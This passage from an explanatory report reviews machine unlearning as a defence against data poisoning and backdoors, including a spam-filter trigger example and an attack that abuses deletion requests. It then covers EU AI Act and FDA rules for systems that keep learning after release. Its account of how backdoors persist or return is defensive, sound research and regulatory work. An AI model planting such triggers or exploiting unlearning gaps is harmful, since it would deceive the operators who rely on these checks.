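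Unlearning sometimes works when the operator knows only part of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that selective synaptic dampening (SSD) removed a BadNets backdoor when only 10% of the manipulated examples had been identified. SSD weakens the weights that matter much more for the bad examples than for the rest of the data. This probably works because all the poisoned images share one trigger. In the spam filter, one poisoned message would be enough to identify the weight for the reference number, and setting that weight to zero would undo the effect of all ten. Schoepf and Foster developed a version of SSD that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But SSD, one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, did not remove their subtler poison.

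Newer work reports progress, but mostly on image classifiers. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) found that earlier methods failed outside the cases they were built for, while its own method did well across a wider range. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method, RELOAD, consistently beat the alternatives at removing poison. However, *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the operator had identified the poison. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, concludes that existing methods often fail to remove behaviour caused by poisoning.

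If a system keeps learning, later updates may bring back what the operator removed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tested this on a language model with three billion weights, which was made to forget a set of facts until it answered none of the questions about them correctly. The model was then trained on 1,000 ordinary instructions, and with most unlearning methods some of the facts came back. The study tested facts rather than planted behaviours, but an operator who relies on unlearning should repeat the test for the removed behaviour after every later update.

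Attackers can also exploit the deletion process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes an attack in which users submit data chosen to make some unlearning methods run much more slowly, then ask the operator to remove it. Limiting submissions from each account would reduce this risk too.

### Rules for systems that change after release

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on high-risk systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI in medical devices. These requirements would therefore cover a bank's loan classifier, but normally not a mail filter. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. As adopted in 2024, it also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to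 prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the article treats accidental errors as a matter of robustness and deliberate attacks as a matter of cybersecurity. This distinction is hard to apply to user feedback, because a mistaken click and a malicious one can look identical. They add that the Act doesn't define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance, so it is unclear how a provider could show that a system that updates every few hours meets the requirement.

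The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered the change. A bank could thus describe in advance how its classifier will learn from repayments, but would probably need a new assessment if it later decided to learn from customers' complaints as well.

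Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. Recital 155, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, describes this monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

These requirements were due to take effect in August 2026 but do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's online copy still shows the earlier wording, so providers should check the amended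 text before relying on the exception.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Under its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for later changes with its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The plan describes the changes, gives a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

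The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The maker of a skin-disease classifier, for example, might plan to retrain it every three months on images from new clinics. In the protocol, the maker would specify who labels the images, which tests each version has to pass for each group of patients, and how clinics receive the update. The maker can't predict which labels will be wrong, so the plan's value depends on whether the tests would catch the effects of wrong labels.

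The FDA's guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law. Changes outside an authorised plan may still need a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when one is needed.
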